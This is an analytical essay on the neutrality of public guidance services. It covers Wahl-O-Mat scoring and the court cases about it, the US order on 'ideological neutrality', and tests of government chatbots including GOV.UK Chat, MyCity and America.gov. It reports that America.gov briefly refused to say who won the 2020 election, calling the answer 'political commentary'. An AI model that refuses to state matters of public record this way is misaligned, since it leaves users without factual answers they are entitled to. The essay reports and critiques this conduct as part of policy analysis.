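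Budgets and facts do differ, though. An election entitles a government to decide how much to spend on vaccination, but tells nobody whether vaccines cause autism. Even so, a government can starve a service because it dislikes what the service tells people, and its motives are hard to prove. A workable test should therefore look at how the government acted. Four questions cover most of it:

- **Open:** can the public see what changed, who decided it and when?
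- **Reasoned:** did the government give reasons that fit the evidence, and did it hold both sides to the same standard?
- **Within the law:** did the decision-maker have the power to do this and follow the required procedure?
- **Correctable:** if the reasons turn out to be wrong, can someone with authority find out and reverse the decision in time to matter?

| | Open | Reasoned | Within the law | Correctable |
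|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator cut, 2017–18 | Partly, because CMS kept its data private | Poorly, because the data were unreliable | Apparently | Yes, but it took until 2021 |
| Navigator cut, 2025 | Yes | Partly, because the sum left out Medicaid | Apparently | Yes, by restoring the grants |
| SHIP's decline | The yearly sums are public, but nobody announced a cut | No reason to assess | Yes | Yes, in any year's budget |
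| CDC page | Only afterwards, when Kennedy took responsibility | No | Unclear | Barely, so far |

On this test the 2025 navigator cut was probably a legitimate decision, even if it was a poor one. CMS announced it six months before the new grant year, published the data and made an argument that opponents could dispute with their own numbers. The 2017 cut does worse, partly because organisations learned of a 41% cut the day before the money was due, which left them no time to challenge it or find other funding. The abolition of Britain's Money Advice Service does fairly well, because the government had commissioned a review and published it, though late.

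SHIP's decline does not look like capture, because there is no sign that anyone wanted SHIP to give different answers. But it does expose a gap in the test, which works only when there is a decision to examine. A legislature could close that gap by requiring an explanation whenever funding per eligible person falls by more than a set amount.

The CDC page does worst. It is unclear whether it broke the law, and the department claims that the law required it. But the people who normally check such text had no part in it, and the reasons given apply a stricter standard to one side than to the other. Correction has also been very weak. The chair of the responsible Senate committee, whose vote the administration needed, obtained only a new footnote. The courts have done more about decisions with direct legal effect. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's changes to the childhood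 vaccine schedule after the American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The order did not cover the web page.

The "reasoned" test requires ministers to treat evidence consistently, not to agree with experts, so it doesn't give experts a veto over elected ministers. An outsider can check for consistency. The CDC page, for example, faults large studies for being observational and then relies on a smaller, cruder one. A government could still pass the test while openly and lawfully wrecking a service it dislikes. The only real protection against that is political, or comes from spreading the funding, as Pennsylvania did.

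The test would be harder to apply to an assistant than to a website. People spotted the CDC's change within a day because anyone could open the page and compare it with an old copy. A minister could get the same result from an assistant by having an official add one sentence to its instructions, and users would see only the answers. The same four questions should apply to government rules on the political neutrality of AI models, though those rules are at least usually published.

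## What does neutrality mean, and can it be measured?

A neutral service favours no provider, party or option except on grounds that it states openly and applies to everyone. A public guidance service has to be neutral between products, between political parties, and between the citizen and the state, and a rule that works in one of these areas can produce bias in another.

### Products, parties and the state

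A service can be neutral between products without praising them equally. Medicare's comparison website can show which drug plans would cost a particular person least, and this is neutral because every insurer faces the same test and the test concerns the user's own costs. A rule for products therefore has to settle which ones are listed, what decides their order and whether any seller pays the service. MoneyHelper avoids the question of order by recommending no products. The auditor who found no breach of neutrality at Germany's patient advice service was looking mainly for favouritism between products.

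Political parties need a stricter rule than insurance plans. A public body can rank an overpriced insurance plan last for every user, but it can't do the same to a party, because there is no agreed measure of a good party. If it ranked parties by the quality of their tax plans, it would be campaigning, however careful its calculations. It may put one party above another only on the basis of the user's own opinions, and it must give every party the same chance to appear.

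The state is a harder case because it is often the other side in the dispute. Suppose a benefits office rejects a disabled man's claim and he asks a public service what to do. Giving both sides equal time would not help him much, because the office has already decided and he needs to know how to challenge it. Neutrality means explaining his rights as fully as his duties, including how to appeal, the deadline and any payment he has not claimed. Testers could measure this by checking whether mistakes and omissions tend to save the state money, much as they could have measured bias towards insurers in patient advice.

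Equal treatment is the right rule for political parties, but it can do damage when applied elsewhere. It would give a poor insurer the same prominence as a good one. On matters of fact, it would justify something like the CDC's revised page on autism, which treats a claim with very weak evidence as one side of an open debate.

### How the Wahl-O-Mat turns answers into a score

The Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting guide, deals only with neutrality between parties and reduces it to arithmetic that anyone can check. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) launched it in 2002. By May 2019 people had used it more than 71 million times, according to bpb's *Nutzungsrekord bei Wahl-O-Mat zur Europawahl* (2019). One in three voters consulted it in the weeks before the 2017 federal election, according to a YouGov figure in DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019). It was in demand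 again before the Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern elections of September 2026, according to Euronews' *Millionen nutzen Wahl-O-Mat* (2026).

The bpb sends every party standing in the election the same form letter with about 80 statements. Each party marks whether it agrees, disagrees or is neutral, and may add its reasons. The team behind the tool, which includes academics, statisticians and education specialists, then picks 38 statements. Users can agree, disagree, stay neutral or skip each one, and can give double weight to those that matter most to them.

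The Wahl-O-Mat lets parties answer for themselves, but not all guides do. The company behind Wahl-Navi, a rival German guide, worked out party positions by reviewing politicians' public statements, according to Vox Pop Labs' *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi*. This makes it harder for a party to present a more popular version of itself, but voters have to rely on the researchers' judgement of each party's position. A party that misrepresents its policy in the Wahl-O-Mat does so publicly and under its own name.

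The scoring grid is in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022):

| Points per statement | Party agrees | Party neutral | Party disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| User neutral | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| User disagrees | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The match is the party's points divided by the maximum it could have earned. Giving a statement double weight doubles both its points and its maximum, and skipping a statement removes it from both totals.

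A party's match can change with the weight a user gives each statement, even if the user's opinions stay the same. For example, a user's answers to three statements might earn a party 2, 1 and 0 points, which is 3 out of 6, or a match of 50%. If the user gives double weight to the third statement, on which the user and the party are opposed, the party still has 3 points but the maximum rises to 8, so the match falls to 37.5%. If the user doubles the first statement instead, the party gets 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

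The bpb's own example has four invented parties and a user who skips two of the 38 statements and gives seven double weight, so the maximum score is 86 points. Party 1 gets 29 points (33.7%), Party 2 gets 49 (57.0%), Party 3 gets 54 (62.8%) and Party 4 gets 34 (39.5%). Without the double weights, Party 1 would have scored 37.5% and Party 4 43.1%, and the order of the parties would have been the same.

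The worked example contains a small error. On statement 21, Party 4 agrees and the user disagrees, which should earn 0 points, but the sheet shows 2. The total of 34 is correct only if that entry is 0. The error changes no result, and readers can find it because the method is published.

A more serious oddity is that the formula mildly rewards vagueness. A neutral answer earns at least half the points whatever the user thinks, so a party that answered "neutral" to everything could never score below 50%. In the bpb's example, it would have earned 50 points out of 86, or 58.1%, and come second, ahead of a party that took a position on nearly every statement. Real parties have good reasons not to try this, since users can see each answer beside their own.

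Other formulas have different side effects. Smartvote, a Swiss guide that matches voters with individual candidates, scores its four answers as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). The program adds up the differences between voter and candidate and divides by the largest possible total (Smartvote, 2026). In its worked example, the differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of 400, a match of 50%. Smartvote has also published a Euclidean version, which squares each difference before adding them up and then takes the square root. That version gives a match of about 36% for the same answers, because squaring gives large disagreements more weight.

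The choice between the two can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose a voter completely disagrees with candidate A on one question and matches her exactly on three. Candidate B differs from the voter slightly on three questions (25 points each) and moderately on the fourth (50 points).

| Formula | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the differences | 75% | 69% |
| Euclidean distance | 50% | 67% |

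Neither result is wrong, because mathematics can't settle whether one head-on disagreement is worse than several mild ones. Someone has to decide, and the best a neutral service can do is choose a formula before the candidates answer, publish it and use it for all of them.

### Who chooses the statements

Even with a perfect formula, the results would depend on the choice of the 38 statements. *Vergleich der Positionen* (Wahl-O-Mat, 2019) lists those for the 2019 European election, which included proposals to tax plastic packaging, limit fishing catches more strictly, distribute asylum seekers proportionally among member states and bring back permanent border controls. Suppose two parties disagree on all four, and a voter sides with Party A on asylum and borders and with Party B on plastic and fishing. Each party scores 50%. If the team replaces the fishing statement with a second one on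 asylum, on which the voter also sides with Party A, then Party A scores 75% and Party B 25%, although no one's views have changed.

According to The European Correspondent's *Find your best match with Vote Swiper*, people have criticized the Wahl-O-Mat in past years for omitting important topics. A list of 38 will always leave some out, so omissions alone are weak evidence of bias. They would be stronger evidence if they regularly favored the same party.

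The team chooses the final statements after the parties have answered. This is sensible, because some statements turn out not to help anyone choose a party. In the bpb's example, all four parties agree with statement 30, so it adds the same number of points to every score. But choosing late also means the team knows how each party answered and could, in principle, work out which selection would benefit which party. There is no evidence that it has done so.

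Outsiders could test the selection, though. The bpb points the public to an online archive of the parties' answers to the chosen statements. A researcher who had their answers to all 80 or so could draw 38 at random many thousands of times, score a representative sample of voters against each draw, and see whether the real selection favoured any party unusually often. A skewed result would not prove bias, because the team is supposed to pick issues that people are arguing about, and those may happen to suit one side. But the team would at least have to explain its choices.

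The 2019 statements are also proposals about what the EU should do, so a party can't be factually wrong about them. If the tool had asked whether sanctions on Russia were working, the bpb would have had to choose between accepting a party's false answer and correcting it during an election. Any assistant that answers open questions will face this problem.

### The Cologne court order

Until 2019, users chose up to eight parties to compare with their answers after responding to the statements. Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, challenged this limit in court shortly before that year's European election. On 20 May, the administrative court in Cologne barred the bpb from offering the tool in that form. According to DW, the court found that the limit disadvantaged smaller and less well-known parties and so violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities. The bpb had argued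 that the software could not be changed to include many more parties, but the court found this "not sufficiently credible".

The tool went offline ten days after the bpb had announced record use. Stefan Marschall, a political scientist in Düsseldorf whose team helps to develop it, regretted the order. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reports that his side argued that the tool contained all the parties and users could choose among them. That is true, but people mostly choose names they know. A voter who had never heard of Volt would have had no reason to tick its box, even if it was her closest match. The display limit therefore favoured the established parties, although it looked the same for everyone.

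The case ended in a settlement. The bpb committed itself to changing the tool, and its costs came to about €4,800, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019). The requester had asked for the expert report showing why the change was technically impossible. The agency replied that by "technical" it had meant conceptual and educational, not software-related. It said it had designed the tool over many years to inform people about parties and had not wanted it to tell them how to vote. This is a reasonable concern about a ranking, but it differs from the software argument the court had rejected.

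The limit no longer applies. According to press material from the bpb, the results page of an edition for Lower Saxony lists all parties by how close they are to the user and gives each party's answers and reasons.

In September 2008 a Bavarian court had already stopped the Wahl-O-Mat for that state's election, which a youth organisation ran under licence, because it left out the ödp, a small ecological party. The organisers had invited six parties using the same criteria as for every earlier edition, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008). Neutrality between parties requires applying the same rule to all of them, but the rule also has to be one that a small party can meet.

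### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Someone who wants help with voting can now ask a general chatbot instead of using the Wahl-O-Mat. The chatbot performs much the same steps, but users don't see them. It selects which issues and parties to mention, takes party positions from its training or a web search, and weights each issue to reach a suggestion. Nobody has to record these choices, and two users with the same opinions may get different suggestions because they phrased their questions differently.

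Volt could ask a court to judge a specific rule, the limit of eight. A chatbot that named only three large parties would have treated Volt worse, but Volt's only evidence would have been screenshots. A party might not even discover that a chatbot had left it out. Small and new parties are probably the most likely to be left out, because less has been written about them for a model to learn from.

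Tests of political lean give some idea of how much chatbots differ. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) cites testing by *The Washington Post* in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, appeared to give ideologically neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases. These results concern opinions on policy, and a model that leans left on rent control could still describe each party's programme fairly to a voter. The scores also depend on someone's judgement of which answers lean left, a step the Wahl-O-Mat doesn't need because the parties supply their own positions.

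A chatbot has a big advantage over a fixed questionnaire. A voter who cares mainly about care homes can ask about them even if none of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements mentions them. Many people could also use an explanation of a statement before they respond to it.

A public assistant could offer both. The model would explain the statements in plain language and quote each party's published reasons, while ordinary software would compute the score from the user's answers and the published grid, so the model would never choose a party. Its explanations could still bias a user's answers, so testers would need to check them, but that is a much smaller job than checking every possible conversation about politics.

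### The American rule on "ideological neutrality"

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (2025), directs US federal agencies to apply two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they choose which AI models to buy.

The two terms do not provide a way to measure neutrality. Frazier and Reddie, a law fellow at the University of Texas and a public-policy professor at Berkeley, point out that agencies have no standard way to evaluate models against the principles, and that it is unclear how skewed a model's answers must be before an agency should refuse to use it. They propose a more precise definition, under which a model is close to neutral if it can make the best case for each side and does not systematically settle contested questions of value in one direction.

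There is a good argument for government involvement. A small number of engineers at a few companies currently decide how models handle contested questions. They have no legal duty to disclose how they do it, and voters can't remove them. A government that buys a model for public work is entitled to specify what it wants, as with any other purchase, and the order is at least a published document that opponents can read and criticise.

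The main objection is that the government of the day is itself a party to political disputes. The order's title names one side's complaint, although the rule is meant to be neutral, and a later president could replace it with the other side's. Without a threshold or a standard test, an official who dislikes a model's answers can call it biased, and the supplier has no measurement to rebut the charge. Suppliers who want federal contracts may then adjust their models to suit whoever holds office, even if no one tells them to.

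The two principles can also conflict when politicians dispute a fact. A model that tells a parent there is no evidence linking vaccines to autism follows the truth-seeking principle but contradicts the health secretary. The order would protect that answer if agencies put truth first, but threaten it if they treated every disagreement between politicians as ideological, so much depends on who decides.

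Frazier and Reddie propose that citizens, rather than officials, set the standard for neutrality. Panels drawn by lot would read a common set of facts and arguments, decide hypothetical cases and explain their reasons. They argue that the panels would be hard to capture because "no one can pack a lottery". Models would work through the same cases, which would stay sealed until the test so that companies couldn't train for them. The models whose outcomes and reasoning came closest to the panel's would get preference in government purchases. A new commission would run the tests. No party could hold more than a bare majority of its seats, and members would serve staggered six-year terms and be removable only for cause.

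The proposal has some weaknesses, several of which its proposers raise. It rewards a model for matching the public's views even when the public is mistaken. The public has no single view on abortion or guns, so the proposers would instead ask whether the model represents the competing views fairly. On technical subjects, the panel will rely heavily on whichever experts prepared its material.

Frazier and Reddie's main proposal also addresses a somewhat different problem from the one a guidance service faces. They are mostly concerned with models that help judges, legislators and officials reach decisions, where it matters whether the reasoning resembles the public's. A citizen choosing a party or appealing against a benefit decision has no use for a model that reasons like the average voter. If most people thought that benefit claimants complained too much, a model that reflected this view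 would be a bad guide for a claimant. For polarised subjects, Frazier and Reddie's fallback is to represent each side fairly, which would suit public guidance better than their main proposal.

### What a published rule can catch

German civic education has relied for half a century on the Beutelsbach Consensus, named after the town where educators met in 1976. It holds that teachers must not impose their opinions and must present as controversial whatever is controversial in politics and scholarship. It is still the profession's central reference point, but people increasingly question it and co-opt it for political ends, according to bpb's *Politische Bildung* (2026). This is unsurprising, since each side can sincerely believe that the other is violating the Consensus, and that kind of dispute is harder to settle than one about a calculation.

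The published formula has also been stable. The sheet in bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014) divides points by the maximum, as the 2022 sheet does. In June 2019, while working on the changes after the court case, the bpb also granted a request for the tool's source code. Anyone who kept a copy could notice if a future government tilted the formula.

This protection matters more now than it did a few years ago, because the agency has become politically contested. Deutschlandfunk's *Zu links, zu rechts?* (2026) reports that the federal interior ministry, which oversees the bpb, wants to realign it, and that media reports suggest more work on left-wing extremism and Islamism. It is not known what would be dropped to make room. Walsroder Zeitung's *Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung* (2026) reports that the presidency was vacant for six months and that the next president resigned after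 five. A former member of parliament for the CSU, the party that runs the ministry, then led the agency for a time, and it now has a new head.

None of this shows that anyone has interfered with the Wahl-O-Mat, and an elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities. But a minister who wanted to influence the tool would focus on who picks the statements rather than on the scoring formula, because a selection with three items on Islamism and none on rents could be defended as a response to current events. Recomputing the scores would not expose this kind of influence, but publishing the rejected statements and the parties' answers to them probably would, or would at least show where to look.

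Open rules are therefore more useful than a promise of balance, but only for the steps that someone has turned into rules. An assistant that computes a voting match, ranks drug plans by a user's yearly cost or works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit can meet the Wahl-O-Mat's standard, and a government that buys one could require it to. But most of what an assistant does is conversation, and even if the operator publishes the assistant's instructions and documents, nobody can calculate the answer a particular user will get.

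## How well do government AI assistants answer?

The only way to judge an assistant that converses freely is to ask it questions and check the replies. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, has tested GOV.UK Chat this way and published some of the results. GDS began building the assistant in 2023 with the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

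### From question to answer

One of the Government Digital Service's (GDS) example questions is "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) and *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, describe the steps from a question like this to an answer.

1. Software looks for personal data in a fixed format, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user.
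2. A safety filter blocks inappropriate questions, including attempts to trick the model.
3. The model decides what kind of message it has received. It can return a greeting, ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, decline a request for advice and suggest another route, or go on to look for an answer.
4. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the closest matches among roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 GOV.UK pages. It moves current and authoritative types of document up the list.
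5. Claude writes an answer from those passages. Its instructions tell it to use nothing else and to ignore what it learned in training. If the passages cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
6. A second filter, which also uses a language model, checks the finished answer for advice, tone and quality. If the answer passes, the user sees it with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

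The software applies the British distinction between guidance and advice by declining requests for advice. A user who asks which pension option to take should get a description of the options or a link, and the second filter is meant to catch any recommendation the model makes anyway.

Each passage keeps the headings above it on the page, so answers should be less likely to repeat a claim without the heading that qualifies it, a common weakness of retrieval. The index updates whenever an official publishes or edits a page, so a new benefit rate reaches users very quickly, as would a mistaken edit.

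The check for personal data is fairly crude. A name or diagnosis has no fixed format, so the software would probably let it through. GDS also warns users not to share such information.

### The pilots

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK phone app. GDS recruited the second group through Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so the group had no Android users.

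The share of answers that GDS judged accurate rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% at its latest. GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and better models. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased a question, so GDS added clarifying questions.

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that users would accept this wait but would like it to be shorter. Users liked seeing the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. GDS has not adopted this because it would have to redesign some of its safety filters, presumably those that check a finished answer.

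GDS reports that the filters stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick the assistant into an inappropriate reply. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found the assistant resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee every future attempt would fail.

GDS's main claim for the service is that it saves people time. Its research found the assistant faster than browsing GOV.UK page by page, but only comparable to the site's search box. The assistant's bigger advantage may be that it can combine pages. The answer for a new parent draws on pages from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department, which a search would have returned separately.

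### What counts as accurate

GDS judges changes to the assistant by six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content retrieved |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK supports every fact in the answer |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details |
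| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The assistant avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content |

The 90% figure comes from subject experts and automated tools, which marked an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of GOV.UK's published content. An answer that covers only part of a question counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true, and GDS found that this was often why answers failed.

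It is lenient in another way, because GOV.UK is both the source and the answer key. If a page is out of date or leaves out an exception, an answer that repeats it will still pass. The 90% also appears to cover only questions that got an answer. If so, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% none. People who get no answer at least know to look elsewhere.

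GDS both built and evaluated the service. It has not published its test questions, and it gives a single figure for all topics, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistant does worse on tax than on passports, or how serious its mistakes are. The 2025 record describes the assistant as "beating industry standards". By March 2026, GDS was describing its accuracy as "in line with industry benchmarks" and higher than that of widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It did not name those assistants or give their scores. The claim is plausible, since a consumer assistant may use an old forum post or another country's rules, but nobody outside GDS can check it.

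The evidence on satisfaction is weaker still. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study lists only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few replies, the true share who found it useful could be from about 60% to 86%, even if the people who replied were typical of the 641. GDS also analysed 576 surveys in the web pilot, but the 73% and 64% do not come from them.

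### A test by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

The first answer was good. Asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the assistant correctly replied that the threshold for savings income was £10,000 and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

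The second answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the assistant said it would not. The tax authority generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold the asset at its market value, so someone who gave away a rental flat that had risen in value by £100,000 could owe tax on that gain without having received any money.

The third answer was correct for some people and wrong for others. A pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, and the reply began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner who also had £3,000 in rental income would have to pay. Further down, the answer suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page. LITRG worries that people will stop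 reading after the first line.

A human adviser would probably have asked whether the pension was the only income. The assistant can ask clarifying questions, but here it apparently treated the question as clear. The marking scheme might also miss this kind of mistake, because a marker could justify scoring the answer as either accurate or incomplete.

LITRG thought the assistant was less accurate on tax than GDS's 90% would suggest, though it gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. LITRG chose the questions itself, so its results can't be used to calculate an error rate. But they show that confident mistakes can get past both safety filters on tax, one of the three subjects users ask about most.

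### The national launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the assistant available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in May, so about 1.4% of them had tried the assistant before it was publicised.

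The government hopes many more people will use the assistant. Trendall reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the department thinks the assistant could handle up to half of the queries. If 50,000 people a day asked the assistant instead of calling, about 4,400 would get an inaccurate or incomplete answer at the pilot's rates. Whether the public would be worse off depends on how often call handlers make mistakes.

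To use the assistant, people need the app and a government One Login account, but they don't have to prove their identity. The app runs on Apple devices with iOS 16 or later, including the iPhone 8, and on phones with Android 10 or later, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. The government's accessibility statement says that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard cannot select individual links in the assistant's answers. This matters because users are supposed to catch the assistant's errors by checking those links.

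In August, the Government Digital Service was still calling the assistant "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). It was working on ways to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question, and planned to start testing a website version later in the year.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. In 2024 the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that following its answers could lead businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers stated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which the city banned in 2020. They also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and the chatbot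 failed to give the correct minimum wage.

Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business, had told a panel that government must not lose people's trust "even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The city nevertheless kept the chatbot online. It added disclaimers telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, corrected some answers, and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer.

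A disclaimer does little for a café owner who asks whether the café can stop taking cash. The owner came to the city's own website because it was supposed to be reliable, and may have no easy way to check the answer. GOV.UK Chat also carries warnings, but it links each answer to the official page, so users can check it quickly.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The chatbot accounted for a tiny part of the spending on MyCity, which had reached $100 million when the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* judged the whole project poorly managed. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that a new city office meant to assess the risks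 of such tools and handle complaints was overdue in July.

### A nutrition site that sent people to Grok

New York ran its own chatbot, but the US health department, HHS, sent people to a commercial one. In early 2026 it launched realfood.gov to promote its new dietary guidelines and invited visitors to type questions into a box. The box sent them to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reported. As the headline suggests, nothing limited Grok to sensible questions about diet.

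An official at the Food and Drug Administration promoted the government's AI nutrition tool as giving parents "clear and concise answers at the click of a button", according to STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*. The tool's site at first told visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food", but replaced "Grok" with "AI" after Nextgov/FCW (2026) sent the administration questions about this. It was unclear whether users should take Grok's answers as government recommendations.

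Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein*, found that some of the answers contradicted the guidelines the site existed to promote. In September the site was still online and still advised eating 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight, according to HHS's *America's New Dietary Guidelines*. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 84 to 112 grams a day.

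Grok would fail under GDS's marking scheme for disagreeing with the official page, although it might have been more accurate than the page. But HHS had put its name on answers it neither wrote nor checked, and a member of the public who got one figure from the site and another from its question box could not tell which one the government endorsed.

### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov, the federal government's own AI assistant, on 29 September 2026. It uses Grok and Google's Gemini and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026).

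*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted several of the president's claims on its first morning. Asked about grocery prices, it answered, using official statistics, that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. By the afternoon it was refusing that question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again.

The next morning, when Lotz asked about the 2020 election, the assistant replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026). It told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won, and by late afternoon it was giving Lotz that answer too. The same day, it was still rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*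 (2026).

Legum's subheading calls this censorship, and an official could have changed the instructions, but there are also more ordinary explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the questions might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that chance determines whether it treats them that way. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so if two people ask at the same moment, one could get an old answer and the other a new one.

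The assistant still answers questions about inflation, a subject just as awkward for the president, which is some evidence against a deliberate purge. A dated record of every change to the assistant's instructions would settle the question. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the agency that Lotz asked about the assistant's restrictions did not immediately reply.

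Whatever the cause, the assistant failed GDS's reliability criterion. It refused to say who won an election, describing the answer as "political commentary", although the result is a matter of official record.

The first day's answers also show how much an assistant depends on its sources. America.gov could contradict the president because the statistics agency's pages did. When Legum used it to check Trump's claim that the country had required 72 vaccine doses for children, it corrected the claim using CDC material. But America.gov's health answers cite the CDC, whose page on autism has already changed. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects and found that it got some right and others wrong.

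### Compared with human services

About 1,100 people a week used GOV.UK Chat in its quiet first seven weeks. Germany's patient advice foundation was advising about 900 a week in early 2025, and Pension Wise holds a little over 2,000 appointments a week. The human services each cover one subject and spend far longer with each person, so these numbers are weak evidence of which does more good. The assistant can grow without hiring counsellors, and it doesn't have to stop accepting new people in the busiest month. People without a suitable phone can't use it.

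The assistant's 90% is not comparable with the 40% of answers from SHIP's Medicare counsellors that were accurate and complete, because the two tests had little in common. GDS marked answers to whatever its users asked, using its own web pages as the standard. SHIP's counsellors were tested by outside researchers, who set the questions themselves. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the assistant and to a government helpline, and have someone other than GDS mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

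Human counsellors have the advantage on local facts. GOV.UK Chat answers from national guidance, and for local matters the app links to the user's council website. Its answers therefore leave out much of what people need, such as their council's rules on social care. New York's MyCity was meant to be a local assistant, but local rules were among its errors. One possible reason is that a model's training data contains far more about American law in general than about New York's exceptions to it. Most American shops may refuse cash, so an assistant that relied on the general pattern would get New York's rule wrong.

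GOV.UK Chat also only explains published rules and can't look at anyone's case. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. In comments on GDS's announcements of the service, members of the public asked about a visa account that would not link and a council tax discount they were expecting, neither of which the assistant could resolve.

Estonia has taken a more cautious approach. Its government chatbots use an older technique that picks out key words and infers what the user wants, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*. They handle subtle questions less well but are unlikely to give misleading answers. They might have failed to answer a question such as the one about the house and the sister, which would have been better for the taxpayer than a wrong answer.

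### From answering to acting

GDS is working on handing users over to staff in the right department, and is experimenting with agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One model for such agents is Ukraine's Diia.AI. A user can type that they need an income certificate, and the system puts one in their account and emails them when it is ready.

Some tasks are fairly safe to give to agents. An unwanted certificate does no harm, and agents could fix a real weakness of GOV.UK Chat, which can't deal with individual cases. But the house-and-sister mistake would be more serious if the assistant also filled in the tax return, because the user would have one less chance to read the guidance and notice the problem. GDS's published accuracy figures measure only answers, so they don't show how often an agent would complete the wrong form.

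According to Lotz, America.gov is due to handle forms, applications and renewals from early 2027, including enrolment in Medicare. An assistant could fill in the enrolment form correctly without mentioning the six-month window for buying Medigap.

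## Whose side should the assistant be on?

An assistant that never told a Medicare applicant about the Medigap enrollment window would pass most accuracy tests, but it would still fail the applicant. The omission might benefit an insurer selling Medicare Advantage plans.

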